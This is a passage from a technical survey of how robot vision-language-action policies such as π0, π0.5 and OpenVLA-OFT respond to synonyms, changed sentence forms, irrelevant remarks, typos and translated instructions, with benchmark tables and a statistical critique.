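| π0.5 | "bowl" → "black bowl" | −20 | No |
| π0 | "plate" → "dish" | −19 | Unclear |
| π0 | "soda" → "pepsi" | +39 | Yes |
| π0 | "Pepsi" → "pepsi" | +44 | Yes |
| π0 | "eggplant" → "purple eggplant", on one task | +61 | Yes |
| π0 | "eggplant" → "purple eggplant", on another task | −30 | Unclear |
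| π0 | "keyboard" → "black keyboard" | +42 | Yes |
| π0 | "plate" → "yellow plate" | −22 | Unclear |

"Switch on the hot plate" is one edit away from "switch on the stove", but two edits away from the usual training wording, "turn on the stove". A single change to the training wording would therefore not necessarily produce the 98-point difference. As in LIBERO-Para, the second change may cause most of the drop.

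General words such as "can", "dish", "drink" and "thing" led to worse results than the specific everyday name, even when that name, like "pepsi", was missing from the robot training data. A policy that only matched keywords from its robot training would not be expected to do better with "pepsi" than with "soda", so some knowledge from the backbone's earlier training probably does influence the robot's movements. But this knowledge is fragile, since capitalizing "pepsi" lowered π0's score by 44 points. Watts and Cui take this as a sign that the policy is sensitive to how the tokenizer splits a word, not just to the word itself.

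Adding a colour word to an instruction can help or hurt. For π0, colour words helped with nouns that don't occur in the Bridge training language, such as "keyboard", and hurt with familiar ones, such as "plate". Perhaps a colour helps the policy find an object whose name is missing from the training data, but only makes an instruction about a familiar object less like that data. This can't be the full explanation, given the results for "eggplant". π0 succeeded in 69% of attempts with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and in 8% without "purple", yet on another task the same colour word lowered its success rate by 30 percentage points. For π0.5 on LIBERO, colour words lowered success in every reported swing that involved them. No fixed rule about colours would therefore work for every task or for both policies.

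### How much could be chance

Watts and Cui did not correct for the number of comparisons. Their π0.5 search covered 426 pairs of phrases, so they expect about 21 significant pairs by chance alone. They found 23 significant sets before removing ambiguous cases. A set can contain more than two phrases, and the published charts show only the largest swing for each task and type of edit, so comparing the two numbers doesn't show how many of the sets were noise.

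Dividing the 5% threshold by 426 is a simple way to correct for 426 comparisons, and it raises the required *z* from 1.96 to about 3.85. With 50 attempts per phrase, any gap of at least 39 points is then significant, whatever the two success rates are. With 72 attempts, 32 points are enough. Smaller gaps are significant only if both rates are close to 0% or both are close to 100%, which is why the table marks some of them as unclear. The swing for "black bowl" would not be significant even if it ran from 100% to 80%. The 426 comparisons apply only to π0.5, so this correction is only a rough guide for π0.

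The 72 attempts for π0 are also not fully independent, because they use only 24 layouts. If a phrase always succeeds or always fails on a given layout, repeating the attempt three times adds no information. However, the attempts for both phrases used the same layouts and random seeds, which makes the comparison more precise than the test assumes. The 19-point loss for "dish" could therefore be real or due to chance, while the 39-point gain for "pepsi" is hard to explain that way.

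Selecting the largest swings exaggerates their size, even if the effects are real. Watts and Cui later derived rewriting rules from such swings and tried them on separate LIBERO tasks. Changing "dish" back to "plate" raised π0.5's success by 24 points, and changing "hot plate", "hotplate" or "burner" to "stove" raised it by 45. Both effects were a little less than half their original size on the new tasks. The 45-point gain comes from only about nine phrases.

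The swings were concentrated in tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning data, where 44% of the pairs differed significantly by at least 18 points, too many to be explained by chance. Only 5% of the pairs did for tasks outside that data. If no single word made any difference, the test would still produce 5% by chance, or perhaps slightly less because the 18-point minimum removes some chance results. The 5% is therefore not evidence of swings outside the fine-tuning data.

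π0.5 may show fewer swings in success on tasks outside its fine-tuning data because it makes little use of the instruction there, rather than because it recognises synonyms better. Watts and Cui favour this interpretation and suggest that the policy uses language only where it has been trained to. On these tasks, π0.5 succeeded about half the time, and even convoluted rewordings made no measurable difference. But wording still mattered, since a longer search for the best phrase for each task raised average success from 52% to 66%.

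### When is a synonym equivalent?

A drop in success after a synonym swap is a fault in the policy only if the new instruction means the same thing as the original. LIBERO scenes contain several objects, and a more general word can fit more than one of them. If there are two bottles on the table, "pick up the bottle" is not a paraphrase of "pick up the wine bottle", and a policy that picks up the other bottle has followed the instruction.

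For this reason, Watts and Cui removed eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 by hand. They removed a set when the ambiguous phrase had the lower success rate, since the ambiguity could explain the loss. They kept a set when the ambiguous phrase did better, since ambiguity is unlikely to explain a higher success rate. They removed none for π0, whose tabletop scenes differ only in the object to move and the place to put it. Since ambiguity could account for a third of the significant sets, it is easy to mistake the effect of an unclear instruction for a failure of language understanding.

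Researchers don't always agree on which synonyms preserve an instruction's meaning. Kim and colleagues told the language model that checked their paraphrases to reject "dish" because it could mean either the plate or the bowl, so LIBERO-Para would have excluded the plate-to-dish substitution. In a LIBERO scene with both objects, this ambiguity might explain part of π0.5's 56-point loss. It is less likely to explain π0's loss on the Bridge scenes, which contain few objects, although that loss is also less certain statistically.

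Kim and colleagues did not always use strict synonyms in their own prompts. They listed "cup" and "container" as replacements for "bowl", but a cup is not a bowl, and a drawer is also a container. One paraphrase in the suite is "put the cheese spread in the vessel", for a scene that contains a bowl and a wine bottle. People would probably choose the bowl because it is hard to put cheese in a wine bottle, but they would have to infer this from the situation.

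The fifteen people who checked a sample of the paraphrases saw each one next to the original instruction, so they could easily tell from the original that "vessel" meant the bowl. A stricter check would show people only the paraphrase and the scene and ask them which of the ten tasks it describes. Their success rate would be a fairer standard for a robot than 100%.

Whether two words mean the same thing also depends on who is speaking. "Hob" is an everyday word in Britain for a cooktop or stovetop, but many Americans may not know it. Kim and colleagues use "Turn on the hob" as an example of an instruction a robot should understand. That is reasonable for a robot sold in Britain, but an American who has never heard the word would fail too. "Hot plate" often means a small portable cooker, so it isn't an exact synonym for a built-in stove, and it contains the word "plate", which is also the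 name of another object in many LIBERO scenes. This may have contributed to the 2% success rate, though a person who saw only one appliance would probably still switch it on.

### Evidence from real robots

Tests on physical robots have so far concentrated on verbs. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) describes experiments with OpenVLA, its smaller relative MiniVLA and a reimplementation of π0 on real versions of Bridge tasks. The instruction changes included new verbs, typos and references to an object's colour or other properties, but none replaced one noun with another. Pairs of tasks, such as putting the carrot or the knife on the plate, started from the same scene, so the policies needed the instruction to determine which task to do. The policies mostly did poorly when the instruction changed. However, with five attempts per condition, a drop in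 one policy's success on one task must be at least 80 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the experiments can't measure the effect of individual verbs.

Yin and Zhang ran a pilot with six tasks on a two-armed robot. Most of their paraphrases change the verb, such as "grasp" for "pick up" or "place" for "stack". The standard VLA-Adapter failed every attempt with either wording, so its results can't show whether the wording matters. A modified version, which processes the instruction with a separate text encoder, succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with the original instructions and 12 of 30 with the paraphrases.

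The three lost successes all came from one task, where "pick up the leftmost cube" became "grasp the cube that is leftmost". This changes the sentence structure as well as the verb, and a drop from five successes to two could easily be chance. On the two tasks that only replaced "pick up" with "grasp", the robot succeeded in all ten attempts with each wording. That fits the simulation results, in which verb synonyms do less harm than noun synonyms, but ten attempts can't rule out a failure rate of 20%. The large losses from noun synonyms, such as those for "range" and "hot plate", were measured only in simulation.

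## Changing the form of the request: reordering, politeness, extra words and typos

A person can keep every object name from the training instruction but change the rest of the sentence, for example by asking politely, adding a remark or mistyping a word. Such changes usually reduce performance less than a new object name does, but the size of the drop varies widely between policies. Hardly any controlled evidence exists on the effects of word order, typos and misheard speech.

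### Sentence forms in LIBERO-Para

Eight of the ten types of change on LIBERO-Para's action axis alter the sentence instead of just replacing the verb. These are the average success rates that Kim and colleagues report across their seven model configurations:

| Type | Stove example | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action wording unchanged | "Turn on the stove" | 82.7 |
| Added adverb | "Carefully turn on the stove" | 70.1 |
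| Polite question | "Could you turn on the stove?" | 64.2 |
| Subordination (an added dependent clause) | "Turn on the stove so that it becomes hot" | 62.7 |
| Need statement | "I need the stove turned on" | 58.6 |
| Coordination (two steps joined by "and") | "Go to the stove and turn it on" | 57.3 |
| Request for permission | "May I have the stove turned on?" | 57.3 |
| Hint | "The stove is still off" | 48.4 |
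| Indirect question | "Is the stove heating up?" | 48.1 |

Every row also includes instructions that rename the object, such as "Could you turn on the cooktop?" for a stove, which is why the first row is at 82.7% although the canonical instructions average 95%. When the object keeps its original name, success is 90.8% with an added adverb and 80.2% with two steps, so these changes alone lower success by about 4 and 15 points. For questions and hints that rename the object, the published success rates are 30% to 34%. Their overall rate of 48% then implies about 65% success when the name stays the same.

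Politeness in itself seems to do little harm. "Could you turn on the stove?" contains the whole training command and only adds words in front of it. "May I have the stove turned on?" is just as polite but breaks the command up, and its success rate is 7 points lower. The averages hide large differences between policies, however. In this table of success rates in percent, the first column covers paraphrases that change only the object wording:

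| Policy | Action unchanged | Adverb | Two steps | "Could you" | Question | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 88 | 88 | 82 | 87 | 60 | 57 |
| π0.5 | 89 | 81 | 71 | 80 | 59 | 58 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on Goal | 74 | 70 | 52 | 70 | 60 | 58 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 71 | 69 | 49 | 69 | 60 | 59 |
| X-VLA | 85 | 73 | 62 | 62 | 44 | 44 |
| VLA-Adapter | 73 | 58 | 41 | 53 | 32 | 29 |
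| π0.5, only the action head trained | 75 | 54 | 46 | 27 | 18 | 28 |

Adding "Could you" to the request lowers the success rate of Xiaomi-Robotics-0 by one point and that of π0.5 with a frozen backbone by 48. Both versions of OpenVLA-OFT do worse when the request has two steps than when it is only a hint. One possible reason is that only one of the ten training instructions contains "and" ("Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside"), so the word may steer the robot towards the drawer. Success rates alone can't confirm this, because they don't show which task the robot attempted instead.

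### Is a hint a paraphrase?

"The stove is still off" describes the scene without asking for anything. To treat it as a request, a listener has to infer that the speaker wants them to turn the stove on. The word "still" helps, because it implies that the speaker expected a change. Switching on the stove is a sensible response for a robot arm that can't talk and knows ten tasks, since there is little else it could do in reply. In a real kitchen, the speaker might not be making a request at all, but only explaining why the soup is cold.

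Kim and colleagues' selection rules are inconsistent. They left out entailment because it involves an inference and doesn't preserve meaning, and they left out changes such as turning a command into a question because these can alter the command's force. But they included questions and hints from their other source, the 1976 classification of requests.

It therefore makes sense to treat questions and hints as a test of inference and to report them separately. The suite has 757 of them, 18% of the total. Without them, average success across the seven configurations would rise only from 60.5% to about 63%, still some 32 points below the rate for the canonical instructions.

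### Word order and point of view

LIBERO-Para doesn't cover word order or the passive voice, because Kim and colleagues considered both unnatural in short commands. LIBERO-X includes them but mixes them with synonyms and other changes.

The nearest controlled test concerns descriptions of where an object should go. Abbas, Seraj and colleagues (2026), in *Same Goal, Different Words*, tested three world-action models, which predict future camera images along with the robot's actions. They used four simulated tabletop scenes with twelve goals in total. For each goal, they ran every model from eight starting positions with three wordings, 864 attempts in all. If the goal was to have a mustard bottle to the right of a raisin box, the three wordings were:

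- direct: a plain command to place the mustard to the right of the box
- target-first: a command to move the mustard so that "the mustard bottle is to the right" of the box
- reference-first: a command to move the mustard so that "the raisin box is to the left" of the bottle

The models reached the requested arrangement 12.2 percentage points less often with the reference-first wording than with the target-first wording (95% interval 8.6 to 15.4). Three of the twelve goals were already true at the start, so the wording couldn't affect the result. On the other nine, the gap was about 16 points, based on the published counts. Length explains little of the gap, because the target-first wording did only 4.1 points worse than the much shorter direct command, and that difference could be due to chance.

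Most of the gap, 18 of the 31 extra successes, comes from the mustard example, where the models succeeded in 20 of 24 attempts with the target-first wording and in 2 of 24 with the reference-first wording. The effect was reversed for one model, Cosmos3 Nano, when the goal was to put a cube behind a bowl. It reached the arrangement in none of eight attempts with the target-first wording and in seven with the reference-first wording. But in at least one of those seven, the robot had moved the bowl instead of the cube, which counted as a success because the scoring only checked where the objects ended up.

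The reference-first wording reorders the objects and also replaces "right" with "left", so a policy that responds to "left" without working out which object it describes would aim for the wrong side. When Abbas and colleagues separately tested the text encoder of another model, FLUX 3 Action, it made this kind of error in six of ten reference-first instructions and in none of the target-first ones. The experiment therefore measures how much a changed point of view hurts performance. Hardly anyone has measured the effect of word order alone, as in "on the plate, put the bowl".

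### Irrelevant remarks

People talking to a robot may also say things unrelated to the task. In *Bring the Apple, Not the Sofa*, Moskalenko, Pugacheva and colleagues (2026) added such remarks to otherwise unchanged commands. They tested five policies. OpenVLA, π0 and the smaller UniAct were tested on all four LIBERO suites, MoDE on LIBERO-Long only, and LLARP in Habitat 2.0, a simulator in which the robot also moves around a home.

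The language model GPT-4.1 wrote the remarks, and experts checked them. Three kinds differ in length: a single word such as "however", a short remark of three to five words, and a long one of seven to ten, such as "the gloomy weather matched her tired and melancholy mood today". Three other kinds are short but resemble robot commands or mention objects. One describes an object, one asks for something the robot can't do ("bite into the soft plum"), and one states where an object is.

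Each remark appeared once before the command and once after it. LIBERO's training instructions have no punctuation, so the researchers left it out here too. One resulting instruction is "the mug is in the microwave put the bowl on the stove", which even a person might have to read twice. These are the success rates in percent, averaged over both positions, for two of the policies:

| Policy | Suite | Original | One word | Short remark | Long remark | Object's location |
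|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.3 | 82.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 | 62.5 |
| OpenVLA | Object | 87.3 | 86.3 | 74.2 | 56.2 | 72.5 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 77.5 | 67.6 | 43.5 | 18.9 | 25.5 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 51.7 | 48.5 | 32.8 | 30.5 | 23.5 |
| π0 | Spatial | 96.7 | 97.5 | 94.9 | 76.9 | 80.9 |
| π0 | Object | 97.5 | 97.4 | 94.8 | 84.9 | 85.9 |
| π0 | Goal | 91.5 | 91.6 | 77.9 | 44.8 | 55.6 |
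| π0 | Long | 88.5 | 84.6 | 78.9 | 64.4 | 73.0 |

Each success rate comes from about 150 attempts, so differences of a few points could be chance, but many of the drops are far larger. UniAct, which resembles OpenVLA, fell from 67.5% to 16.0% on Goal when the instruction included a remark about an object's location. MoDE, which uses a frozen text encoder, lost less on Long, falling from 95.5% to 80.3% with a long remark.

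In their abstract, Moskalenko and colleagues report that random remarks can reduce performance by less than 10%, while remarks of the same length that sound similar to the command can reduce it by about 50%. That contrast fits LLARP best. When the remark came before the command, LLARP's success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.8% for a short random remark and to 46.2% for one about an object's location. The gap is much smaller on LIBERO. Averaged over OpenVLA, UniAct and π0 on all four suites, the success rate was 80% with the original command, 63% with a short random remark and 54% with a remark about a location. A long random remark lowered it further, to 48%.

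The position of the remark also matters. On Goal, π0 succeeded in 69.0% of attempts when an impossible request came before the real command and in 50.3% when it came after. LLARP did better when a remark about a location came after the command, succeeding in 58.9% of attempts, so no single rule about where to put the important words would suit both policies.

Videos of the attempts show robots pursuing the wrong targets. When a long remark was added to "turn on the stove", π0 picked up a cup. In Habitat, the robot's task was to find a lid and move it to the black table, but a remark about an apple on the sofa led the robot there, where it began picking up unrelated objects.

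The losses are largest on Goal, as one would expect where only the instruction identifies the task. OpenVLA's 31-point loss on Object with a long remark is more surprising, since the scenes in that suite largely reveal the task. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) offers a partial explanation. The study tested four policies on instructions with a wrong noun and on entirely random sentences. For π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7, the wrong noun had a limited effect on Spatial, Object and Long and a larger one on Goal. Random sentences lowered the success of all four policies in every suite tested. Unfamiliar text can apparently disrupt a policy's movements even when the policy hardly needs the words to choose its target.

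### How people phrase requests

Moskalenko and colleagues also paid crowdworkers to rephrase the commands, five per command. The workers often added words such as "please" and "could", and they used a wider vocabulary than the original commands. Average success for the same three policies on LIBERO fell from 80% to 60%. The largest drop was UniAct's on Object, from 86.5% to 44.6%. The paraphrases change both words and sentence structure, so these results show the total effect of human phrasing, not the effect of politeness alone.

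The crowdworkers saw the original command, which may have kept their versions close to it. Watts and Cui avoided this problem by showing people a video of the robot completing each task. They received 37 responses from acquaintances aged 11 to 85, who wrote down how they would ask an eight-year-old, an adult and a robot to do the same thing. The result was 392 phrases, typos included. Watts and Cui then tested π0 on twelve simulated Bridge tasks with these phrases and three other sets:

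| Phrasing | Number of different phrases | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 12 | 36.1 |
| Natural, written by a model | 186 | 26.0 |
| Convoluted, written by a model | 72 | 24.5 |
| Written by people | 363 | 23.0 |

The policy did about as badly with people's own phrases as with deliberately convoluted ones. Results with model-written natural phrases were within 3 points of those with human phrases, so model-written phrases are a usable substitute for this policy, though they slightly overstate its performance. The 13-point gap between canonical and human phrasing is less certain because each task has only one canonical phrase, and Watts and Cui advise caution with that figure.

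On ten LIBERO tasks that were in π0.5's fine-tuning data, convoluted wording cut the success rate from 97% to 47%. On eighteen tasks that were not in the data, the success rate was 52% with canonical wording, 50% with natural wording and 48% with convoluted wording, and these differences are too small to distinguish from chance. Ordinary rephrasing did much less harm on fine-tuned tasks. In a separate test with natural phrases written by a model, π0.5 succeeded in 93.6% of attempts.

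This contrast is the main support for Watts and Cui's suggestion that the policy uses language only where it has been trained to. On a fine-tuned task, convoluted wording can remove the cue the policy learned to rely on. If π0.5 mostly acts on the scene rather than the instruction in unfamiliar tasks, rewording has no such cue to remove.

This is plausible but probably isn't the whole explanation. The eighteen unfamiliar tasks come from the suite of ninety for which Kirouane and colleagues put the floor at 22%. Unless these eighteen are unusually easy to guess from the scene, a success rate of 52% means that π0.5 uses the instruction to some extent. It may respond to object names that remain in a convoluted sentence. Running the same tasks with wrong instructions would show how much of the 52% depends on the words.

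### Typos and misheard words

A typo can affect a policy because the tokenizer may split "appel" into different pieces from "apple". The main studies of wording leave typos out or don't measure them separately. Kim and colleagues excluded spelling changes as too minor to be meaningful variation. Moskalenko and colleagues excluded typos because software can correct them beforehand. Watts and Cui kept people's typos but didn't report results for the affected phrases. In their closest controlled result, π0 did 44 points worse on one task because of the capital letter in "Pepsi". This shows that spelling can matter, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary typos cause failures.

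Unlike typos, speech recognition errors usually replace one correctly spelled word with another. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recognizer transcribed a noisy recording of the command "Heat down" as "Feet down". The language model that processed the transcript then identified "feet" as the object to switch off. For a robot policy, such an error could be as harmful as a new object name.

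*From Sound to Sense* (2026) has the most informative controlled comparison, though it tests a system that finds described objects in aerial images, not a robot. The system succeeded in 81.0% of cases with the correct text, 80.8% with transcripts from a speech recognizer trained on 81,000 descriptions from the same field, and 53.0% with transcripts from a weak recognizer. The weak recognizer's errors were concentrated in words such as "upper-left" and "bottom", which often distinguish the target from similar objects nearby. Robot instructions such as "open the top drawer" depend on the same kind of word.

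Speech recognition errors may be rare when commands are short and the recognizer is good. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) reports a robot arm test in which three people each spoke 30 commands. The system recognized 97.9% correctly, and the errors occurred only in longer instructions with several steps. If the same held elsewhere, misheard commands could lower a policy's success rate by only about 2 percentage points. But with only three speakers, the 95% interval for the accuracy extends down to 91.9%. The test also didn't measure how a learned policy acts on a faulty transcript.

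Some policies, such as *VLAS* (2025), take speech directly, which avoids transcription errors but doesn't guarantee better results. In the aerial-image study, the best system that worked directly from speech reached 72.0%, well above the result with the weak recognizer but below the result with the good one.

### Tests on real robots

Google's reports on its own robot models include changes of sentence form, but they don't allow a clear comparison between types of change. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes a robot that packs a lunch bag and receives each instruction in Spanish, rephrased, with added description or with heavy typos, such as "gren grapes into the rht comprtment of the grey bx". Its successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), reports substantial gains in "instruction generalization", but this category combines paraphrases, typos, other languages and different levels of detail,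 so the gains could come from any of the four.

Reports also label the same kind of change differently. *Gemini Robotics* classifies instructions that give positions in brackets, such as "the green grapes (top left)", as added description. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), which tests related policies in generated video, classifies such instructions as rephrasing.

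Outside the companies that build these models, testing has often been informal. In *Evaluating pi0 in the Wild*, Wang, Leonard and colleagues found it hard to benchmark every feasible task rigorously, so they turned to "vibe-checking", asking π0 to do whatever seemed relevant. This works well for discovering failures but gives a poor estimate of how often a particular sentence form causes them.

Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, come closest to a controlled test of sentence form on a real robot. They had π0.5 put an apple in a pan, kept the apple in the same place and changed only the instruction:

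| Change | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | "Put the red apple in the pan." | Success |
| Passive | "The apple should be picked up and placed on the pan." | Success |
| Shortened | "apple on pan" | Success |
| Word order | "Onto the pan, place the apple." | Failure |
| Typos | "pickup teh appel an put it on the frying pan" | Failure |
| Too little detail | "Put the apple away." | Failure |
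| Too much detail | A command that also prescribes the approach, the grip and the release | Failure |

A rambling instruction of about forty words also succeeded, while a fifteen-word sentence failed, so length alone doesn't explain the results. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts per wording, and every success rate is either 0 or 100%, as it would be after a single attempt. The table therefore shows that these failures can happen on a real robot, but not how likely they are.

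The wordings also differ in ways other than the feature each is meant to test. The sentence with typos says "frying pan" where the original says "pan". Five instructions, including the reordered one, contain "onto". Four of them failed, and the rambling one, which succeeded, also contains "on the pan". Watts and Cui found a similar small effect in simulation, where replacing "onto" with "on" and "into" with "in" raised π0.5's success by 2.5 points on the affected phrases. The failure of "Onto the pan, place the apple" may therefore have as much to do with the preposition as with the word order.

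## Instructions in languages other than English

A translation describes the same task as the canonical instruction but usually shares none of its words, and most policies trained on English instructions can hardly use it. When only the instruction identifies the task, they succeed about as often as they would with no instruction. When the scene makes the task clear, they still complete many tasks, so averages over both kinds of scene greatly overstate how much the policies understand.

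### Nine languages on LIBERO

Dong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Language Matter?*, used Google Translate to turn the instructions of the four LIBERO suites into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese. They then gave the translations to OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 and changed nothing else. The table gives success rates in percent, with the lowest and highest results among the nine languages:

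| Suite | OpenVLA-OFT, English | OpenVLA-OFT, other languages | π0.5, English | π0.5, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.6 | 49.2 (Korean) to 64.0 (French) | 97.8 | 67.8 (Chinese) to 75.4 (Portuguese) |
| Object | 98.4 | 73.2 (Arabic) to 97.8 (Spanish) | 98.8 | 67.8 (Korean) to 80.8 (French) |
| Goal | 97.9 | 6.4 (Arabic) to 15.2 (French) | 97.6 | 11.4 (Korean) to 16.8 (Chinese) |
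| Long | 94.5 | 65.0 (Chinese) to 84.4 (French) | 93.4 | 70.8 (Spanish) to 77.6 (French) |
| Average | 97.1 | 50.8 (Arabic) to 65.3 (French) | 96.9 | 55.4 (Korean) to 61.2 (French) |

Dong and colleagues summarise this as a drop of 30 to 50%, which is accurate but easy to misread. The averages fell by 31.8 to 46.3 points for OpenVLA-OFT and by 35.7 to 41.5 points for π0.5.

The 40% fall in success greatly understates how much understanding the policies lose when instructions are translated. On Goal, where success depends on the instruction, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 11.0% over the nine languages and π0.5 averaged 13.7%, while a policy that ignores the words can reach 10%.

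The average loss across suites can be much higher than the loss in a scene with one obvious task. With French instructions, OpenVLA-OFT lost 31.8 points on average but only 0.8 on the Object suite. It lost 0.6 on Object in Spanish. The Goal suite alone accounted for 65% of the average loss in French. If the benchmark had a second suite like Goal in place of Object, that average would have been about 52 points.

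### Comparison with no instruction

Unlike Dong and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also tested policies without an instruction. They tested twelve models on LIBERO with instructions in Chinese, French, Russian and Arabic. The models were OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, ABot-M0, Cosmos Policy (which builds on a model that predicts video) and eight policies that each pair one of two versions of the vision-language model Qwen with one of four types of action head.

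They report their results as "relative performance", which sounds like a ratio but is a difference in percentage points:

$$\text{relative performance} = \text{success in the other language} - \text{success in English}$$

A loss in percentage points is almost the same as the percent loss when the English success rate is near 100%, but greatly understates it when the rate is low. On SimplerEnv, one of the Qwen policies had a success rate of 41.7% in English and 30.2 points lower in Chinese, so it lost almost three quarters of its successes.

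These are the success rates of π0.5 on LIBERO, in percent:

| Suite | English | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.5 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 74.0 | 72.0 | 66.0 |
| Object | 99.0 | 66.5 | 71.0 | 67.5 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| Goal | 94.0 | 16.0 | 9.5 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 9.0 |
| Long | 93.0 | 73.0 | 76.0 | 69.5 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Average | 95.9 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 52.4 |

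Success rates fell by an average of 38 to 42 points in the four languages and by 43.5 points with no instruction. The translated instructions preserved only 4% (Russian) to 13% (French) of the success that depended on the English instruction. Almost all the published rates are multiples of 0.5, which is consistent with 200 attempts per suite. If so, chance could easily explain why Russian and Arabic did slightly better than no instruction, but it is less likely to explain the French result.

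π0.5 also seems to understand a little Chinese. It succeeded in 16.0% of attempts on Goal in this test and in 16.8% in the one by Dong and colleagues. Both results are further above 10% than chance would normally produce.

OpenVLA-OFT did no better with non-English instructions than with none. Its average score fell by 27.8 to 29.8 points in the four languages and by 27.5 points without an instruction. On Goal, it scored 10.0% in all four languages and without an instruction. The scores of a policy that picked tasks at random would vary by about 2 points between tests, so five identical results suggest that OpenVLA-OFT did the same task every time, regardless of the instruction. (The paper's table of absolute rates repeats ABot-M0's row under OpenVLA-OFT's name, so the absolute figures for OpenVLA-OFT here come from the published differences and the paper's other tables.)

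The other models mostly show the same pattern on Goal. In French, Russian and Arabic, the success rate was at most 32.5% in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and language. The exception was Cosmos Policy in French, which reached 50.0%, but the same model reached only 15.0% in Russian and 9.0% in Arabic. The nine models with a Qwen backbone, whose pretraining included Chinese, kept success rates of 37.0% to 96.0% in Chinese, with large differences between action heads.

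### A misleading floor on SimplerEnv

Chen and colleagues also tested four of the Qwen policies on the Bridge tasks in SimplerEnv. Without an instruction, three of them never succeeded, and the fourth had a success rate of only 4.2% on one task. These sparse scenes mostly show what the task is even without an instruction, so the policies probably failed because an empty instruction was unlike anything in their training.

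Even a high success rate with non-English instructions is weak evidence of understanding in these tests. One policy put the eggplant in the basket in 95.8% of attempts when the instruction was in Arabic and in 83.3% when it was in English. The same policy put the carrot on the plate half the time with English instructions but never with Arabic ones. Perhaps almost any text triggers the usual movement in the eggplant scene. Wrong instructions in Arabic would test this, but Chen and colleagues did not use them.

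### What the robot does instead

Dong and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen failures and noted the first movement in each that went irrecoverably wrong. This was the approach to the target in 53 cases and the grasp in 18. They conclude that the policies mainly fail to connect the instruction with the right object or place. That is plausible, but every task begins with an approach, so many first mistakes would occur there anyway. A similar count of failures with English instructions would have provided a comparison.

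Kirouane and colleagues have more direct evidence, from a policy trained on both English and Greek instructions. At the end of each attempt on LIBERO-Goal, they checked which of the ten tasks the robot had completed. The robot had completed a different task in 82% of its failures with Greek instructions and in none of its failures with English ones. In those Greek attempts, it moved well enough to complete a task but did the wrong one.

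Of the 42 attempts with a wrong choice, 29 ended with the bowl on top of the cabinet. This was also the most common mistake when Kirouane and colleagues deliberately gave the Greek instruction for a different task. These results come from a single training run with 100 attempts per condition, so another run might favour a different task.

Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. When told in French to turn on the stove, one policy put the bowl on the plate instead. Another, told in Chinese to put the cream cheese in the basket, went to the cream cheese but failed to complete the task. Some failures may therefore come from poorer movements after the policy has chosen the right object.

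### Where the two evaluations disagree

The evaluations by Dong and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues have two policies and three languages in common. Each cell below shows the loss in percentage points, first as measured by Dong and colleagues and then as measured by Chen and colleagues:

| Policy | Suite | Chinese | French | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Spatial | 30.0 / 28.0 | 25.0 / 22.5 | 29.8 / 25.5 |
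| π0.5 | Object | 29.2 / 32.5 | 18.0 / 28.0 | 30.4 / 33.5 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 80.8 / 78.0 | 84.0 / 84.5 | 84.8 / 85.5 |
| π0.5 | Long | 21.0 / 20.0 | 15.8 / 17.0 | 20.0 / 21.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 41.8 / 11.0 | 33.6 / 12.0 | 44.8 / 14.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 22.4 / 2.0 | 0.8 / 1.0 | 25.2 / 2.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 88.1 / 89.0 | 82.7 / 89.0 | 91.5 / 89.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 29.5 / 12.5 | 10.1 / 12.5 | 23.7 / 13.5 |

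For π0.5, the two evaluations are within 5 points of each other in eleven of twelve comparisons. For OpenVLA-OFT, they agree fairly well on Goal but not elsewhere. With Chinese instructions on Spatial, the loss was 41.8 points in one evaluation and 11.0 in the other. About 5 points of that gap come from the different English baselines (97.6% and 92.5%), and the rest is too large to be due to chance.

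The results most likely differ because the two teams tested different copies of OpenVLA-OFT. Chen and colleagues used a copy trained on all four suites together. Dong and colleagues don't name theirs, but their English scores of 97.6, 98.4, 97.9 and 94.5 are identical to those that Kim, Finn and Liang published for four separate copies, each fine-tuned on one suite. Dong and colleagues either tested these copies, which would more easily explain the disagreement, or took the English scores from the earlier paper.

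Tests with reworded English provide little support for this. Fei and colleagues found that rewording lowered the separate copies' results by 15.6 points overall and the combined copy's by 14.0. This 1.6-point difference is far smaller than the one in the multilingual results.

On Object and Long, the results for OpenVLA-OFT disagree only in Chinese and Arabic and nearly match in French. An unfamiliar script may disturb the separate copies more, even in scenes where they hardly need the instruction. The rest of the data from Dong and colleagues fits this explanation. On Object, OpenVLA-OFT lost less than 2 points in French, Spanish and Portuguese, about 6.5 in Japanese and Vietnamese, and 20 to 25 in Korean, Thai, Chinese and Arabic. Testing both versions with the same translations would show whether the choice of copy explains the gap.

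Until someone does this, a statement such as "OpenVLA-OFT loses 45 points in Chinese" needs to specify which copy was used. The result on Goal doesn't depend on the copy, since both fall to about 10%.

### Mixing English words into the sentence

People who speak several languages often mix them, which linguists call code-switching. Chen and colleagues tested a simple version by having a language model, GPT-5.2, replace one to three nouns or verbs in each translated instruction with the English originals while keeping the word order. A French version of "turn on the stove" might become "allumez la stove". A second model checked that the meaning was the same.

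These few English words recovered much of the lost success. The table shows success rates on Goal in percent, first for the full translation and then for the mixed sentence:

| Policy | Chinese | French | Russian | Arabic |
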